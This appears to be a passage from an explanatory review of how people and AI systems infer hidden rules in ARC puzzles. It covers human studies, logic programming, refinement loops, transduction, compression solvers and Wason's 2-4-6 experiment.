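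The order in which people drew their answers gives some idea of what they saw as objects. Johnson and colleagues closely examined a puzzle in which red and yellow objects have to line up with a blue one. Participants took varied routes, but many passed through the same intermediate grids. Some drew the answer one object at a time, while others copied the input and moved the red and yellow objects into place. Wrong answers usually had the right shapes and colours and were correctly aligned in one dimension. The winning program from an earlier ARC competition made different errors on this puzzle, stretching some shapes and wrapping one around the edge of the grid. Johnson and colleagues judged these patterns by eye, so the evidence is only suggestive.

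Participants also described each rule in words, and puzzles with longer average descriptions had lower accuracy (a correlation of −0.50). This would fit with longer rules being harder to find, but the averages included descriptions from people who had failed, and someone who only half understands a rule may write more or less than someone who knows it. People often used familiar concepts to divide up the grid. In the alignment puzzle, a couple of participants called a single cell at the side of a box its "tail". Johnson and colleagues think that people may use ordinary language to help come up with rules, perhaps alongside a more abstract language of thought.

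*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) tested 1,729 people on all 800 public puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet had divided equally between a training set and a harder evaluation set. Most people received five puzzles, and each puzzle went to about ten or twelve people. Of the 800 puzzles, 790 were solved by at least one person. Ahn and colleagues used fewer puzzles in their test, CogARC, but gave each person many more of them. Forty people took it under supervision on a video call, and another 220 took it online with a two-hour limit.

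| Study | People | Puzzles | Average solved within three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues | 95 | 40 | 83.8% |
| LeGris and colleagues, training set | 783 | 400 | 76.2% |
| LeGris and colleagues, evaluation set | 946 | 400 | 64.2% |
| Ahn and colleagues, supervised | 40 | 75 | 89.5% |
| Ahn and colleagues, online | 220 | 75 | 80.1% |

The studies' results differ partly because the researchers chose puzzles and participants differently. Johnson and colleagues left out puzzles with large outputs. Ahn and colleagues used only puzzles whose input and output grids were the same size, and excluded online participants who solved ten or fewer. LeGris and colleagues included every puzzle, so their figures are the best guide to the whole collection. However, about a quarter of the people working on the evaluation set left early, so the true average for that set could be anywhere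 from 55.9% to 68.9%, depending on how they would have done.

In the study by LeGris and colleagues, a second attempt raised accuracy on the training set from 59.9% to 72.6%, although the only feedback was that the first answer was wrong. About 70% of wrong answers had the correct height and width, and around one in ten was a copy of a grid already on the screen, most often the test input.

Ahn and colleagues found that people often made the same mistakes. In a puzzle about completing a rotated pattern, 54 people gave the correct answer at the first attempt, but 71 gave one of three common wrong answers. Many of them drew a wrong answer as directly as others drew the right one, which suggests that they had found a definite rule other than the intended one.

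LeGris and colleagues looked for a similar pattern by dividing the number of distinct wrong grids by the total number of grids people submitted. This ratio was lower for easier puzzles, but it would tend to fall anyway when more people answer correctly, because correct answers add to the total without adding wrong grids. It is therefore weaker evidence of shared mistakes than the counts from Ahn and colleagues.

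In the online CogARC experiment, difficulty rose with three raters' judgements of the rule's complexity (a correlation of 0.61) but had almost no relation to the size of the grid (0.05) or the number of colours (−0.05). Ahn and colleagues conclude that the difficulty came from working out rules and not from perception. This seems right if perception means taking in a large or colourful grid. It is less clear if perception includes deciding what the objects are, since even a small grid with two colours can be divided into objects in several plausible ways.

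### Giving machines objects and positions

The simplest way for a program to find objects is to group neighbouring cells of the same colour. It starts with one cell, adds every neighbour of that colour, and repeats this for each added cell until there are none left to add. This finds the red square and the bar. But it also splits a two-coloured object, and merges two objects of the same colour if they touch.

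Once a program has objects, it needs a way to represent where they are. Joffe and Eliasmith (2025), in *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, use vectors, which here are long lists of numbers. Adding two vectors produces one that resembles both, so a single vector can store several things. Binding two vectors, written ⊛, produces one that resembles neither, but a program that has one of the originals can approximately recover the other. The vector for a position *x* is φ(*x*), and binding two positions adds them:

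φ(*x*) ⊛ φ(*y*) = φ(*x* + *y*).

Binding a position with φ(3) therefore moves it three cells to the right. The input of pair 1, with red at 1 and the bar at 5, becomes

*S* = RED ⊛ φ(1) + BAR ⊛ φ(5).

The same operation can change the reference frame. Binding the whole scene with φ(−5) gives

*S* ⊛ φ(−5) = RED ⊛ φ(−4) + BAR ⊛ φ(0).

Red is now at −4 and the bar is at the origin, as in the bar's frame in the table. Binding with φ(0) changes nothing, so the last term is BAR.

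Joffe and Eliasmith's solver searches for short programs that act on objects represented in this way. It solved 83.1% of the puzzles in 1D-ARC, a simpler collection of one-dimensional puzzles much like the red-square one. On ARC-AGI-1, it solved 10.8% of the training puzzles and 3.0% of the evaluation puzzles. Full grids have more complicated objects and more varied rules, and the scores don't show which caused more trouble. A solver with a convenient way to represent positions must still find the right objects and the right rule.

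Banwait (2026) argues in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* that perception is the main obstacle in the ARC-AGI-3 games, which have grids of up to 64 by 64 cells and no instructions. In a small test, an AI model received the opening screens of two games in various formats. Banwait scored its descriptions on details such as which object the player controls, what the goal is and how to win, with a maximum of 28 points overall.

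| What the model received | Points out of 28 |
|---|---|
| Text giving every cell and every connected object | 3 |
| Enlarged pictures of the separate objects | 3 |
| Computed relations, such as which objects the player can reach | 15 |
| Guesses about what each object is for, with a way to test each guess | 20 |
| A map with computed relations and guesses | 25 |

A list of objects barely helped the model. It improved when it also received relations between the objects, such as one object sitting exactly halfway between two others, or a small shape matching a larger one after a quarter turn. Guesses about each object's role in the game helped even more. However, Banwait had developed the guessing method on these two games and knew which format had produced each answer while marking. On 23 other games, the method identified the object the player controls in only 6 of the 14 that used a keyboard.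 Banwait's system therefore presents relations as facts and roles as guesses for the model to test.

Banwait also gave a model the first level of one game, showing the grid either as a table of numbers or as a picture. The model failed after 200 to 300 moves with the table but succeeded in 12 to 24 moves with the picture. This was a single trial, but the difference is large. On a harder level, the model failed with pictures alone and succeeded in six moves after reading an explanation of what the objects were and how they worked. Banwait takes this to show that the model could already plan and had only misperceived the scene. But the explanation also revealed much of the hidden rule. The model may have seen the objects correctly and failed to guess what they did, which would be a failure of abduction.

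In two longer runs on the public games, the system completed 143 of 183 levels without the map and written briefing and 138 with them, although it used fewer moves on the levels it completed with them. The runs also differed in other ways, including their length, and Banwait does not treat the comparison as a measure of what perception contributed. The strongest systems also don't seem to need people to pick out the objects for them. Banwait reports that Prime Agent, in which Claude Opus 5 writes its own code to find patterns in the raw grid, scored 95.5 on the public games.

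### More than one way to divide a scene

All of these programs assume that there are definite objects to find. Spratley, Ehinger and Miller (2023), in *Unicode Analogies*, call this assumption "objectivist" and argue that it misrepresents human vision. A child may see a tree stump surrounded by mushrooms as a dining table for small creatures. The figure 8 can be seen as two touching circles, one line that crosses itself or a shape with two holes, and the useful description depends on the viewer's goal.

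Spratley and colleagues built puzzles that depend on this flexibility, using characters from the world's writing systems. Each puzzle has two rows of characters, and the solver picks the missing last character from four options. A row might contain characters with three, two and one dots, or characters whose lines meet at a growing number of points. Most characters have several features that could matter, and only the other characters in the puzzle show which one does.

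Thirty people with graduate degrees answered 55.5% of these puzzles correctly, while the best neural network answered 31.1% and guessing would score 25%. This shows that the networks Spratley and colleagues tested had not learned to pick out the relevant feature. They did not test programs with built-in objects, so the experiment does not show that such programs would do worse. The puzzles were also hard for people, and some may have had more than one defensible answer because one person had labelled the characters by hand.

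The objection is strongest against a program that fixes its objects before looking for a rule. A solver can instead treat the division into objects and the rule as a single hypothesis, and revise either part when a prediction fails. Take the row with red cells at 1 and 3 and a bar at 8, and suppose an example shows the red cells ending at 5 and 7. Someone who saw two separate squares would have expected 6 and 7. They can keep the two squares and complicate the rule, so that one square goes to the bar and the other stops two cells behind the first, or they can keep the rule and treat the red cells as a single object.

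Bayes' rule can compare these options. Suppose the solver began 90% confident that there were two objects, and the more complicated rule takes five extra bits to write. The odds in favour of a single object are then

0.1 / (0.9 × 2^(−5)) ≈ 3.6.

The solver should now prefer the division that seemed unlikely at first, because it keeps the rule simple.

People do seem able to change their minds in this way. Johnson and colleagues point out that what counts as an object in ARC varies from puzzle to puzzle, for example when one shape hides part of another, and that people handle this well. Hinton's cube suggests that changing descriptions is easier with the examples in view. He thought people could switch between quite different descriptions of an object while looking at it, but only in simple or familiar cases while imagining it.

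Revising the division into objects and the rule together makes the search much larger. There are 115,975 ways to divide ten coloured cells into groups, and each may have a different best rule. A solver who always groups connected cells of the same colour has only one division to try, but will miss any puzzle in which an object has two colours or is split by a gap.

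## How computer systems search for a rule

A computer can test far more rules than a person can, but it can't test every program for every way of dividing a grid into objects. The designer of a rule-finding system has to decide which concepts to give it, which rules it should try first and how it should use the ones that fail. Researchers worked on these questions for decades before they had language models, often with logic programs, which are lists of facts and if-then rules that a computer uses to derive further facts.

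### Abduction and induction with logic programs

In abductive logic programming, which Antonis Kakas, Robert Kowalski and Francesca Toni surveyed in 1992, the programmer supplies three things:

- a program *P*, containing the facts and rules already known
- a set *A* of permitted assumptions
- a set *C* of constraints that no explanation may violate

Given an observation *O*, the computer looks for a set of assumptions Δ from *A* that, together with *P*, implies *O* without violating *C*.

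In the puzzle with the hidden cells, red has stopped in cell 6, and a card covers cells 7 to 10. *P* contains the rule that red stops in a cell if there is a bar in the next one. The permitted assumptions are that there is a bar in cell 1, in cell 2, and so on, and the constraint is that no uncovered cell contains a bar. The computer works backwards from the observation and finds that a bar in cell 7 would make red stop in cell 6. *P* doesn't include this bar, but the assumption is permitted and violates no constraint, so the computer returns it as an explanation. If the card covered only cells 8 to 10, the same assumption would violate the constraint, and the computer would find no explanation. It could not suggest that something else had stopped red, because the permitted assumptions are only about bars.

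Inductive logic programming, which Stephen Muggleton named in 1991, looks for an unknown rule, whereas abduction in the sense Peirce used in 1878 infers a case from a known one. The programmer supplies background knowledge, positive examples and usually negative ones. The computer looks for rules that, together with the background knowledge, imply all the positive examples and none of the negative ones.

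Muggleton's 1995 system Progol starts from a single example and collects what the background knowledge implies about it. For pair 1 of the red-square puzzle, it might produce this:

red ends in 4 if red starts in 1, the bar is in 5, 4 = 1 + 3 and 4 = 5 − 1.

It then replaces the numbers that vary with variables:

red ends in *z* if red starts in *x*, the bar is in *y*, *z* = *x* + 3 and *z* = *y* − 1.

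Every rule Progol considers for this example keeps some of these conditions and drops the rest. Keeping the two that contain *x* gives "move three cells right", and keeping the two that contain *y* gives "go to the cell just left of the bar". Both also fit pair 2. Progol prefers short rules that cover many examples, but these two are equally long and cover the same examples. A negative example would distinguish between them. If red does *not* end in cell 4 when it starts in cell 1 and the bar is in cell 8, the three-cell rule is wrong.

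Despite its name, inductive logic programming performs abduction in Peirce's later sense. As with BACON, its main limitation is that the programmer supplies the concepts, in this case bars, subtraction and starting cells.

### Why the best explanation is hard to find

Even choosing among known explanations can take too long. In *The Computational Complexity of Abduction* (1991), Tom Bylander, Dean Allemang, Michael Tanner and John Josephson studied a version of this problem in which each hypothesis would explain some of the findings. The best explanation is the most plausible combination of hypotheses that explains all of them. They proved that finding it is NP-hard in general. This means that no known method is both exact and reasonably fast on every large case, and most experts doubt that one exists.

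With 30 possible diseases, there are 2³⁰ combinations, or about a billion, and a computer that checks a million combinations a second needs about 18 minutes to check them all. With 50 diseases, it needs about 36 years. Shortcuts can give wrong answers. Suppose a patient has six symptoms, and all the diseases are equally rare.

| | Symptoms it would explain |
|---|---|
| Disease A | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Disease B | 1, 3, 5 |
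| Disease C | 2, 4, 6 |

A program that always adds the disease that explains the most symptoms not yet explained starts with A, and then has to add both B and C to cover symptoms 5 and 6. But B and C explain all six symptoms without A.

Bylander and colleagues traced the difficulty to three sources: hypotheses that exclude one another, hypotheses that cancel one another's effects, and the need to find the *most* plausible combination. They also described a restricted class of problems that a computer can solve quickly.

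The result matters less for systems that use heuristics, or rules of thumb, than it may seem to, because it concerns the worst cases and many real cases are easier. The program in the example still found an explanation, though it included an unnecessary disease. A heuristic system doesn't guarantee the best explanation, so its user generally can't tell whether a better one exists.

The theorem also applies to a list of hypotheses that someone has already drawn up, with their plausibilities. An ARC solver has no such list, and the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. But a computer can usually check a program in a fraction of a second by running it on a few small grids, so a solver can make many wrong guesses as long as some of its guesses are good.

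The first ARC solvers enumerated their guesses. According to *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a paper on solving ARC through simulated evolution, purely symbolic systems dominated from 2020 to 2022, and many of them tried every program up to a certain length. Researchers initially used neural networks in program search to choose which programs to try first. Language models now generate many of the guesses.

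### Refinement loops

In a refinement loop, a system repeatedly turns a program into a slightly better one, using feedback on how well the program performed. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), a report on that year's ARC competition, calls these loops the central theme of the year. In the most common version, a language model looks at the examples and writes a program. Other software runs the program on each example input and shows the model how the results differ from the correct outputs, and the model then revises the program. The loop ends when the program reproduces every example or the budget runs out.

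The table shows two such loops on the red-square puzzle, written in the small language from earlier. The red square should end in cell 4 in pair 1 and cell 5 in pair 2.

| | Loop A | Loop B |
|---|---|---|
| First program | `then(until(touching(bar), right), left)` | `repeat(2, right)` |
| Where red ends | 3 and 4 | 3 and 4 |
| Mismatch | one cell too far left, twice | one cell too far left, twice |
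| Revision | remove the final `left` | change 2 to 3 |
| Second program | `until(touching(bar), right)` | `repeat(3, right)` |
| Where red ends | 4 and 5 | 4 and 5 |
| Answer for the new input | cell 7 | cell 4 |

In Peirce's later terms, writing a program is abduction, running it is deduction, and comparing its output with the examples is induction. A mismatch shows how far off the program is and in which direction. But both loops receive the same feedback and end with a program that fits the examples. The model's first guess determined the answer, and the loop can't correct it because no mismatch remains. ARC's official rules allow two attempts at each test input, so a system that runs several loops can submit both answers.

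Jeremy Berman's solver runs many programs through this process at once, keeping the more successful ones and asking the model to improve them. An early version, which wrote Python, scored 53.6% on ARC-AGI-1. The next version, described in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, replaced the Python programs with rules in plain English. It scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1, at $8.42 per puzzle, and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2. The two versions also used different language models, so the improvement can't be attributed to English alone. Some rules, such as "complete the symmetrical pattern", are short in English but would be long in Python. However, a language model has to apply the English rule and may make mistakes, so a failed check could mean either that the rule is wrong or that the model misapplied it.

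Other developers have put loops around existing models. The company Poetiq published a loop for Gemini 3 Pro, and Chollet and colleagues tested it. Imbue (2026), another AI company, used its own loop with several models. Both loops were scored on ARC-AGI-2.

| Model | Alone | With a loop | Cost per puzzle with the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Poetiq) | 31% | 54% | about $31 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Imbue) | 12.1% | 34.0% | $2.67 |
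| Gemini 3 Flash (Imbue) | 34.0% | 61.4% | $2.42 |

With the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, Imbue reached 95%. These gains are large, but they don't show how much the feedback contributed. The loop cost 38 times as much per puzzle as Gemini 3 Pro by itself, which cost $0.81, so some of the improvement may come from more attempts.

A loop also can't do much for a model whose guesses are poor. *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, by Trelis, describes how two people worked on this approach for three months and scored 1.67% on ARC-AGI-2. One remedy is to train the model on its own attempts. SOAR, by Julien Pourcel, Cédric Colas and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, does this and solves 52% of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. Even failed programs can be useful for training. `repeat(2, right)` is wrong for the red-square puzzle, but a model can learn from it as a solution to a puzzle in which red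 ends in cells 3 and 4. In *Solution Summary*, an account of the 2025 competition, the contestant ironbar proposes training on failed programs in this way while the system is working on a puzzle, and prefers code to direct prediction because a computer can check code.

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, do something similar without outside software. Chollet and colleagues quote Claude Opus 4.5 finding a flaw in its solution and looking at the grid again. The amount of reasoning varies widely. Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle with 96 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000 to solve the same puzzle. Unless the model also runs code, it has to work out the rule's outputs itself, so its checks are less reliable than a program's.

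### Predicting the output directly

In transduction, a neural network receives the examples and the new input and predicts the new output, without first stating a rule. Many such systems first train on the puzzle in front of them, which researchers call test-time training. Since the correct output for the new input is unknown, the system makes practice puzzles from the examples. In the red-square puzzle, it could

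1. hide the output of pair 2, and train the network to predict it from pair 1 and the input of pair 2
2. do the same with the pairs exchanged
3. make more practice puzzles by mirroring the rows or changing the colours
4. give the trained network both pairs and the new input.

In a mirrored practice puzzle, cell 1 becomes cell 10, so red goes from 10 to 7 and the bar is at 6. Red now moves left in both pairs, so the practice puzzle is consistent. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning* reports that this kind of training made a network up to six times as accurate. A language model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) reached 53% on ARC-AGI-1's public validation puzzles.

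None of these practice puzzles helps the network choose between the two rules, because mirroring and recolouring keep the gap at three cells. Its answer will depend on what it learned from other puzzles before it saw this one.

A transductive system has no program to run on the examples, so it needs another way to judge its answers. The ARChitects, a team that entered the 2024 and 2025 competitions, compared candidate grids by rotating and reflecting the whole puzzle. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) says the system preferred grids to which the network assigned high probability in several of these orientations. The ARChitects' 2025 system instead began with a blank output grid, filled in the cells and then repeatedly improved its guess, according to the team.

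NVARC, a team from the chipmaker NVIDIA, won the 2025 contest. It trained a small language model on a very large number of artificial puzzles, then trained it again on each contest puzzle, and scored 24.03% on ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles. Other researchers have not used language models. Hu, Cy and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem*, treated each puzzle as turning one image into another, and reached 60.4% on ARC-AGI-1 with a network trained only on ARC data. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, which revises its answer up to 16 times, has only 7 million parameters and scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

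Artificial training puzzles don't always help, even when carefully made. Nguyen and Trinh generated 12,000 rules and accepted a puzzle only if each of up to eight similar rules failed on at least two of its six pairs. The red-square puzzle would not pass, since "move three cells right" fits both of its example pairs. When they added almost 96,000 of these puzzles to NVARC's further training, the model scored 28.61% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with an average of 31.72% after further training on real puzzles alone. The artificial puzzles may have been too unlike the real ones. Only 10% of their outputs were the same shape as the input, compared with 70% in the public evaluation set.

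### Compressing the examples

A third approach looks for the shortest complete description of the examples. The description has two parts, the rule and whatever corrections the rule needs:

total length = length of the rule + length of the corrections.

A rule is useful only if it saves more bits than it takes to state. Listing where red ends up in the two pairs takes 6.6 bits, at about 3.3 bits each. "Move three cells right" takes the 8 bits assumed earlier, so it is longer than the list. With a third pair the list grows to 10 bits, and the rule becomes the better description. Most ARC grids contain much more information. An output of 100 cells in ten colours takes 332 bits to list, so even a fairly long rule can be shorter than the list after a single example.

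CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, applies this idea with a neural network that starts with random parameters and trains on a single puzzle. Training reduces an estimate of the total length, which counts both the information stored for the puzzle and the errors in reproducing its known grids. Because this estimate changes smoothly with the parameters, the system can improve its description in small steps instead of trying one program after another. According to Chollet and colleagues, the network has 76,000 parameters, takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on an ordinary gaming graphics card, and solves 20% of the evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 4% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. These scores are low by current standards, but the network uses no other training data, so its success must come from the puzzle's examples and the assumptions its makers built into it.

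AlexNot, the compression-based solver by Case and Danger, alters a population of programs and keeps the best, without using a neural network. Because the programs are explicit, a person can read the rule behind each answer. AlexNot needs about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle. A version for measurements taken over time has rediscovered differential equations from physics, biology and business, much as BACON rediscovered Kepler's third law.

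Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC and scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. They take this as evidence that symbolic and neural methods do better together. Comparing that score with NVARC's winning 24.03% makes the evidence look stronger than it is. When Nguyen and Trinh ran a later version of NVARC's model alone, it averaged 28.96%, and repeated runs with identical settings had a standard deviation of 1.94 points. If Case and Danger used that version, AlexNot added between two and three points, and part of that gain could be luck.

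### Do the methods solve different puzzles?

In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) give better evidence that methods complement each other. They trained two copies of the same language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on the same puzzles. One copy learned to write Python programs (which they call induction), and the other learned to predict the output grid. To create the training puzzles, they wrote programs for 100 ARC puzzles by hand, each with a second program that generated suitable inputs. A language model then recombined these programs into 100,000 new puzzles.

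Li and colleagues tested both models on 400 harder puzzles from ARC-AGI-1. The program writer produced 2,048 programs per puzzle, and the software discarded those that failed on any example. In a combined system, the grid predictor answered only when no program fitted the examples. They ran the experiment with two sets of training puzzles, one of them devised with a stronger model.

| | Puzzles from the weaker model | Puzzles from the stronger model |
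|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | 11.07% | 18.78% |
| Predicting the grid | 13.50% | 15.25% |
| Combined | 19.50% | 26.50% |

In the right-hand column, the separate scores add up to about 34%, and the combined system solved 26.5%. The overlap between the two models can therefore be at most about 7.5% of the puzzles, so only one model solved most of the puzzles that either could solve.

Li and colleagues trained many models from different random starting points to test whether two models might solve different puzzles just by chance. Models that wrote programs tended to solve the same puzzles as one another, as did models that predicted grids directly. Writing programs worked better for exact calculation and for rules that combine several concepts, while direct prediction worked better for concepts that are easy to see but hard to define.

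About 9% of the programs that fitted the examples gave a wrong answer on the test input. This suggests that few wrong rules fit all the examples in a complete ARC puzzle, though the figure isn't comparable with He and colleagues' 80%, which measured something else. The 9% may be too low for hard puzzles, since most programs that fit probably come from puzzles the model finds easy. In about half of the puzzles where wrong programs fitted, most of the fitting programs were right, so a simple vote among them would have given the correct answer.

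In *LogiDynamics*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared two methods, answering directly and stating a rule first, in ten language models with no special training for the task. They call the first method induction, though this report calls it transduction, and the second abduction followed by deduction. The table gives average accuracy for several kinds of problem, including a test of hidden rules for lists of numbers.

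| Problem | Answering directly | Stating a rule first |
|---|---|---|
| Word analogies, multiple choice | 55.70% | 59.13% |
| Picture analogies, multiple choice | 38.88% | 53.93% |
| Symbol patterns, multiple choice | 28.58% | 37.69% |
| Symbol patterns, free answer | 19.18% | 11.33% |
| Number lists, multiple choice | 44.96% | 52.93% |
| Number lists, free answer | 43.92% | 40.85% |

Stating a rule helped models answer multiple-choice questions, especially hard ones. But on symbol patterns and number lists, it made the models do worse when they had to produce the answer themselves, as an ARC solver does. Zheng and colleagues found that the models were worse at inferring a rule than at applying one. A list of options may help a model reject a bad rule, because a rule that leads to none of the options must be wrong.

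In these tests, the models stated one rule and applied it without checking it. Accuracy improved substantially when Zheng and colleagues had the models generate up to ten rules and choose one, or check a rule and revise it. This fits the results from Li and colleagues, whose program generator did well only because the software could discard nearly all of the generated programs.

### Solvers under contest conditions

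Entrants in the ARC competition have twelve hours to solve 240 hidden puzzles on four modest graphics processors without internet access. Nguyen and Trinh tried three open models under these limits.

| Model | How it answers | Score on ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| NVARC's, after further training | trains on each puzzle, then predicts the grid | 33.06% (average of five runs) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | reasons at length and answers, then writes a program and checks it on the examples | 44.03% |
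| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | reasons at length, with a tool for checking programs | 56.67% |

The systems with program checks did better, but they also used much larger models. The middle system scored 26.81% before Nguyen and Trinh changed how it used its time. They limited how long it could reason, gave every input one long attempt before any input got a second, and added the program check. The same base model scores 42.36% with no time limit, so the changes may mostly have recovered accuracy lost to the limit. The program check did help separately, because a program that fitted the examples was usually right on the test input too, and it supplied a good second answer.

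Other teams scored much higher in 2026. In *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on the 4 December results, Faisal (2026) says that four teams passed 85% on the private puzzles and that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25%. Faisal credits the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and to systems that adapt during the test, but does not describe Chen's solver. The rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* require prize-winners to publish their solutions, so other researchers can examine how the two approaches were combined. Tufa Labs, which came second, had already won a prize in the separate contest for interactive games. ARC Prize (2026) describes that entry as a small open language model that plays by writing and running code.

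### Is transduction abduction?

A network that puts red in cell 7 produces the answer that the touching rule implies, but does not output the rule itself. Whether it has performed abduction depends partly on what counts as a hypothesis.

One argument that a transductive network has inferred a rule is mathematical. The network takes the examples and a new input and returns an output. If the examples stay the same and only the new input changes, the network becomes a function from inputs to outputs, which is the kind of thing a hidden rule is. In Corfield's triangle, this function is a candidate for *g*. Chollet and colleagues take a similar view of test-time training, regarding the network's parameters as the program that the system refines. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network in which all the puzzles share one set of parameters, but each also has its own learned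 list of numbers. That list is the only part specific to the puzzle, so it works rather like a rule, though one that nobody can read.

However, a candidate for *g* must also reproduce the examples, and the network's function is not guaranteed to do so. Li and colleagues could check a program against the examples, but they could not check a direct prediction this way. Test-time training makes the function more likely to reproduce the examples, because it trains the network to predict each one from the others, but the network may still fail on some of them.

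A network could also produce the right grid without anything like a rule, for instance by adapting the output of a similar puzzle from its training. Testing it on more grids can distinguish these cases. A row of ten cells has 45 possible arrangements with red somewhere to the left of the bar. If the network, given the same two pairs, puts red next to the bar in all 45, it behaves as if it were following the touching rule. If it does so only when the gap is three or six cells, it has learned something narrower.

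Peirce's form of abduction requires more than this behaviour. It concludes that there is reason to suspect that A is true, so A has to be something that can be true or false, which a function can't be. The claim "the maker's rule gives the same outputs as this function" can be true, but in pure transduction neither the network nor anyone else makes it. Transduction is therefore better described as a way to reach the answer an abduction would support than as abduction itself, even when the network behaves consistently. This matters in practice because someone who has the touching rule in words can see that it differs from the three-cell rule whenever the gap isn't three, and can ask for an example of that kind. With only the network's answer, they would have no rival rule to compare it with.

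A stated rule does not prove that a system used abduction. In Nguyen and Trinh's system, Qwen3.8-27B writes its program after it has given its first answer. Even if the program fits every example, the model may not have used that rule to produce the answer.

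## Testing a guessed rule by acting

The solver of an ARC grid puzzle can't ask for another example, because the puzzle's maker chose all the examples in advance. In other tasks the reasoner chooses what to observe next by trying an input, building an object or pressing a key. A wrong guess then does less harm, as long as the reasoner picks a test that the guess could fail.

Suppose the solver of the red-square puzzle could draw any row of ten cells and see where red ends up. Three of the rules considered so far fit both pairs, and they make these predictions:

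| Row the solver draws | "Move three cells right" | "Move right until touching the bar" | "Go to the cell just left of the bar" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red at 3, bar at 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Red at 3, bar at 9 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Red at 6, bar at 2 | 9 | never touches the bar | 1 |

The first row can't separate the rules. The second separates the three-cell rule from the other two. Earlier, the three-cell rule had a probability of 80% and the touching rule 20%, if they were the only candidates. The solver's uncertainty, measured in bits, is then

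−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.72.

The second row removes all of it, and the first removes none. The third row separates all three rules and could also produce a result that none of them predicts. If red ended in cell 3, touching the bar from the other side, the solver would have to return to abduction, with a strong hint that red moves *towards* the bar.

### Wason's three numbers

People often choose tests like the one in the first row. The British psychologist Peter Wason showed this in an experiment reported in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (1960). He told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule he had in mind. To find the rule, each student wrote down more sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and Wason said whether each set fitted. The students kept a written record so they didn't have to remember earlier answers.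 They were to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident of it.

The rule was "three numbers in increasing order". Six students got it right with their first announcement. Another 13 announced one wrong rule, nine announced two or more, and one never announced a rule. The most common wrong first announcement was "increasing in intervals of two".

The six successful students had tried 8.0 sets on average before announcing a rule, while the 22 who began with a wrong one had tried 3.7. Of those 22, 15 had tried only sets that agreed with every reason they had given. Being told that a rule was wrong didn't always help, since in just over half of such cases the student's next set still fitted the rejected rule. One student announced that the middle number was the mean of the other two. After hearing that this was wrong, the student tried 6, 10, 14, then 7, 11, 15, then 2, 25, 48, and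 announced that the difference between the first two numbers, added to the second, gives the third. For numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, the two announcements are

*b* = (*a* + *c*)/2 and *c* = *b* + (*b* − *a*),

which are the same rule. Two other students also repeated a rule in different words.

Wason concluded that the students who announced several wrong rules were unable or unwilling to test their hypotheses. Whether they were unwilling is hard to judge from the numbers they wrote down, because a student who tries 6, 8, 10 to test "increasing in intervals of two" may be looking for reassurance or may equally be checking whether the rule ever fails.

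### When a positive test can fail

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, separated these two possibilities. In their terms, a positive test uses a case that the person expects to fit the true rule, and a negative test uses one that the person expects not to fit. Wason's students mostly used positive tests. A positive test is a real test whenever the answer could be "no", which depends on how the guessed rule relates to the true one. The table shows the possibilities for someone who guesses "increasing by two".

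| True rule | Relation to the guess | Positive test | Negative test |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Increasing" | contains the guess | can never refute it | 2, 4, 7 fits, which refutes it |
| "Three even numbers" | overlaps the guess | 1, 3, 5 doesn't fit, which refutes it | 4, 6, 2 fits, which refutes it |
| "Consecutive even numbers" | lies inside the guess | 1, 3, 5 doesn't fit, which refutes it | can never refute it |
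| "Decreasing" | has nothing in common with the guess | 6, 8, 10 doesn't fit, which refutes it | 6, 4, 2 fits, which refutes it |

The last case can't occur in Wason's task, because 2, 4, 6 fits both the guess and the true rule. Wason deliberately set up the first case, in which positive tests can't refute the guess. If the students may use whole numbers from 1 to 100, 96 sets increase by two, and all of them also fit the true rule, "increasing". About 16% of the other 999,904 sets are increasing, so a negative test chosen at random has roughly one chance in six of refuting the guess. A negative test that gets the answer "no" doesn't refute it. For example, 6, 4, 2 doesn't fit Wason's rule, but it doesn't fit "increasing by two" either, so "no" is the answer a student with that guess would expect.

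Positive testing works better when the property in question is rare. Klayman and Ha give the example of an astrophysicist with a rule about which stars have planets. Suppose that 100 stars out of 1,000 have planets, and that the rule picks out 100 stars, of which 60 have them (these numbers are invented). Testing a star that fits the rule will refute it 40% of the time. Testing a star that doesn't fit will refute the rule only if the star has planets, which happens 40 times in 900, or about 4%. More generally, if the rule picks out *k* cases out of *N*, and *k* cases have the property, but the two sets don't match exactly, a positive test is more likely to refute the rule than a negative one whenever *k* is less than half of *N*. Most things people want to explain are exceptions, so positive testing is a sensible habit, even though it works poorly in Wason's task.

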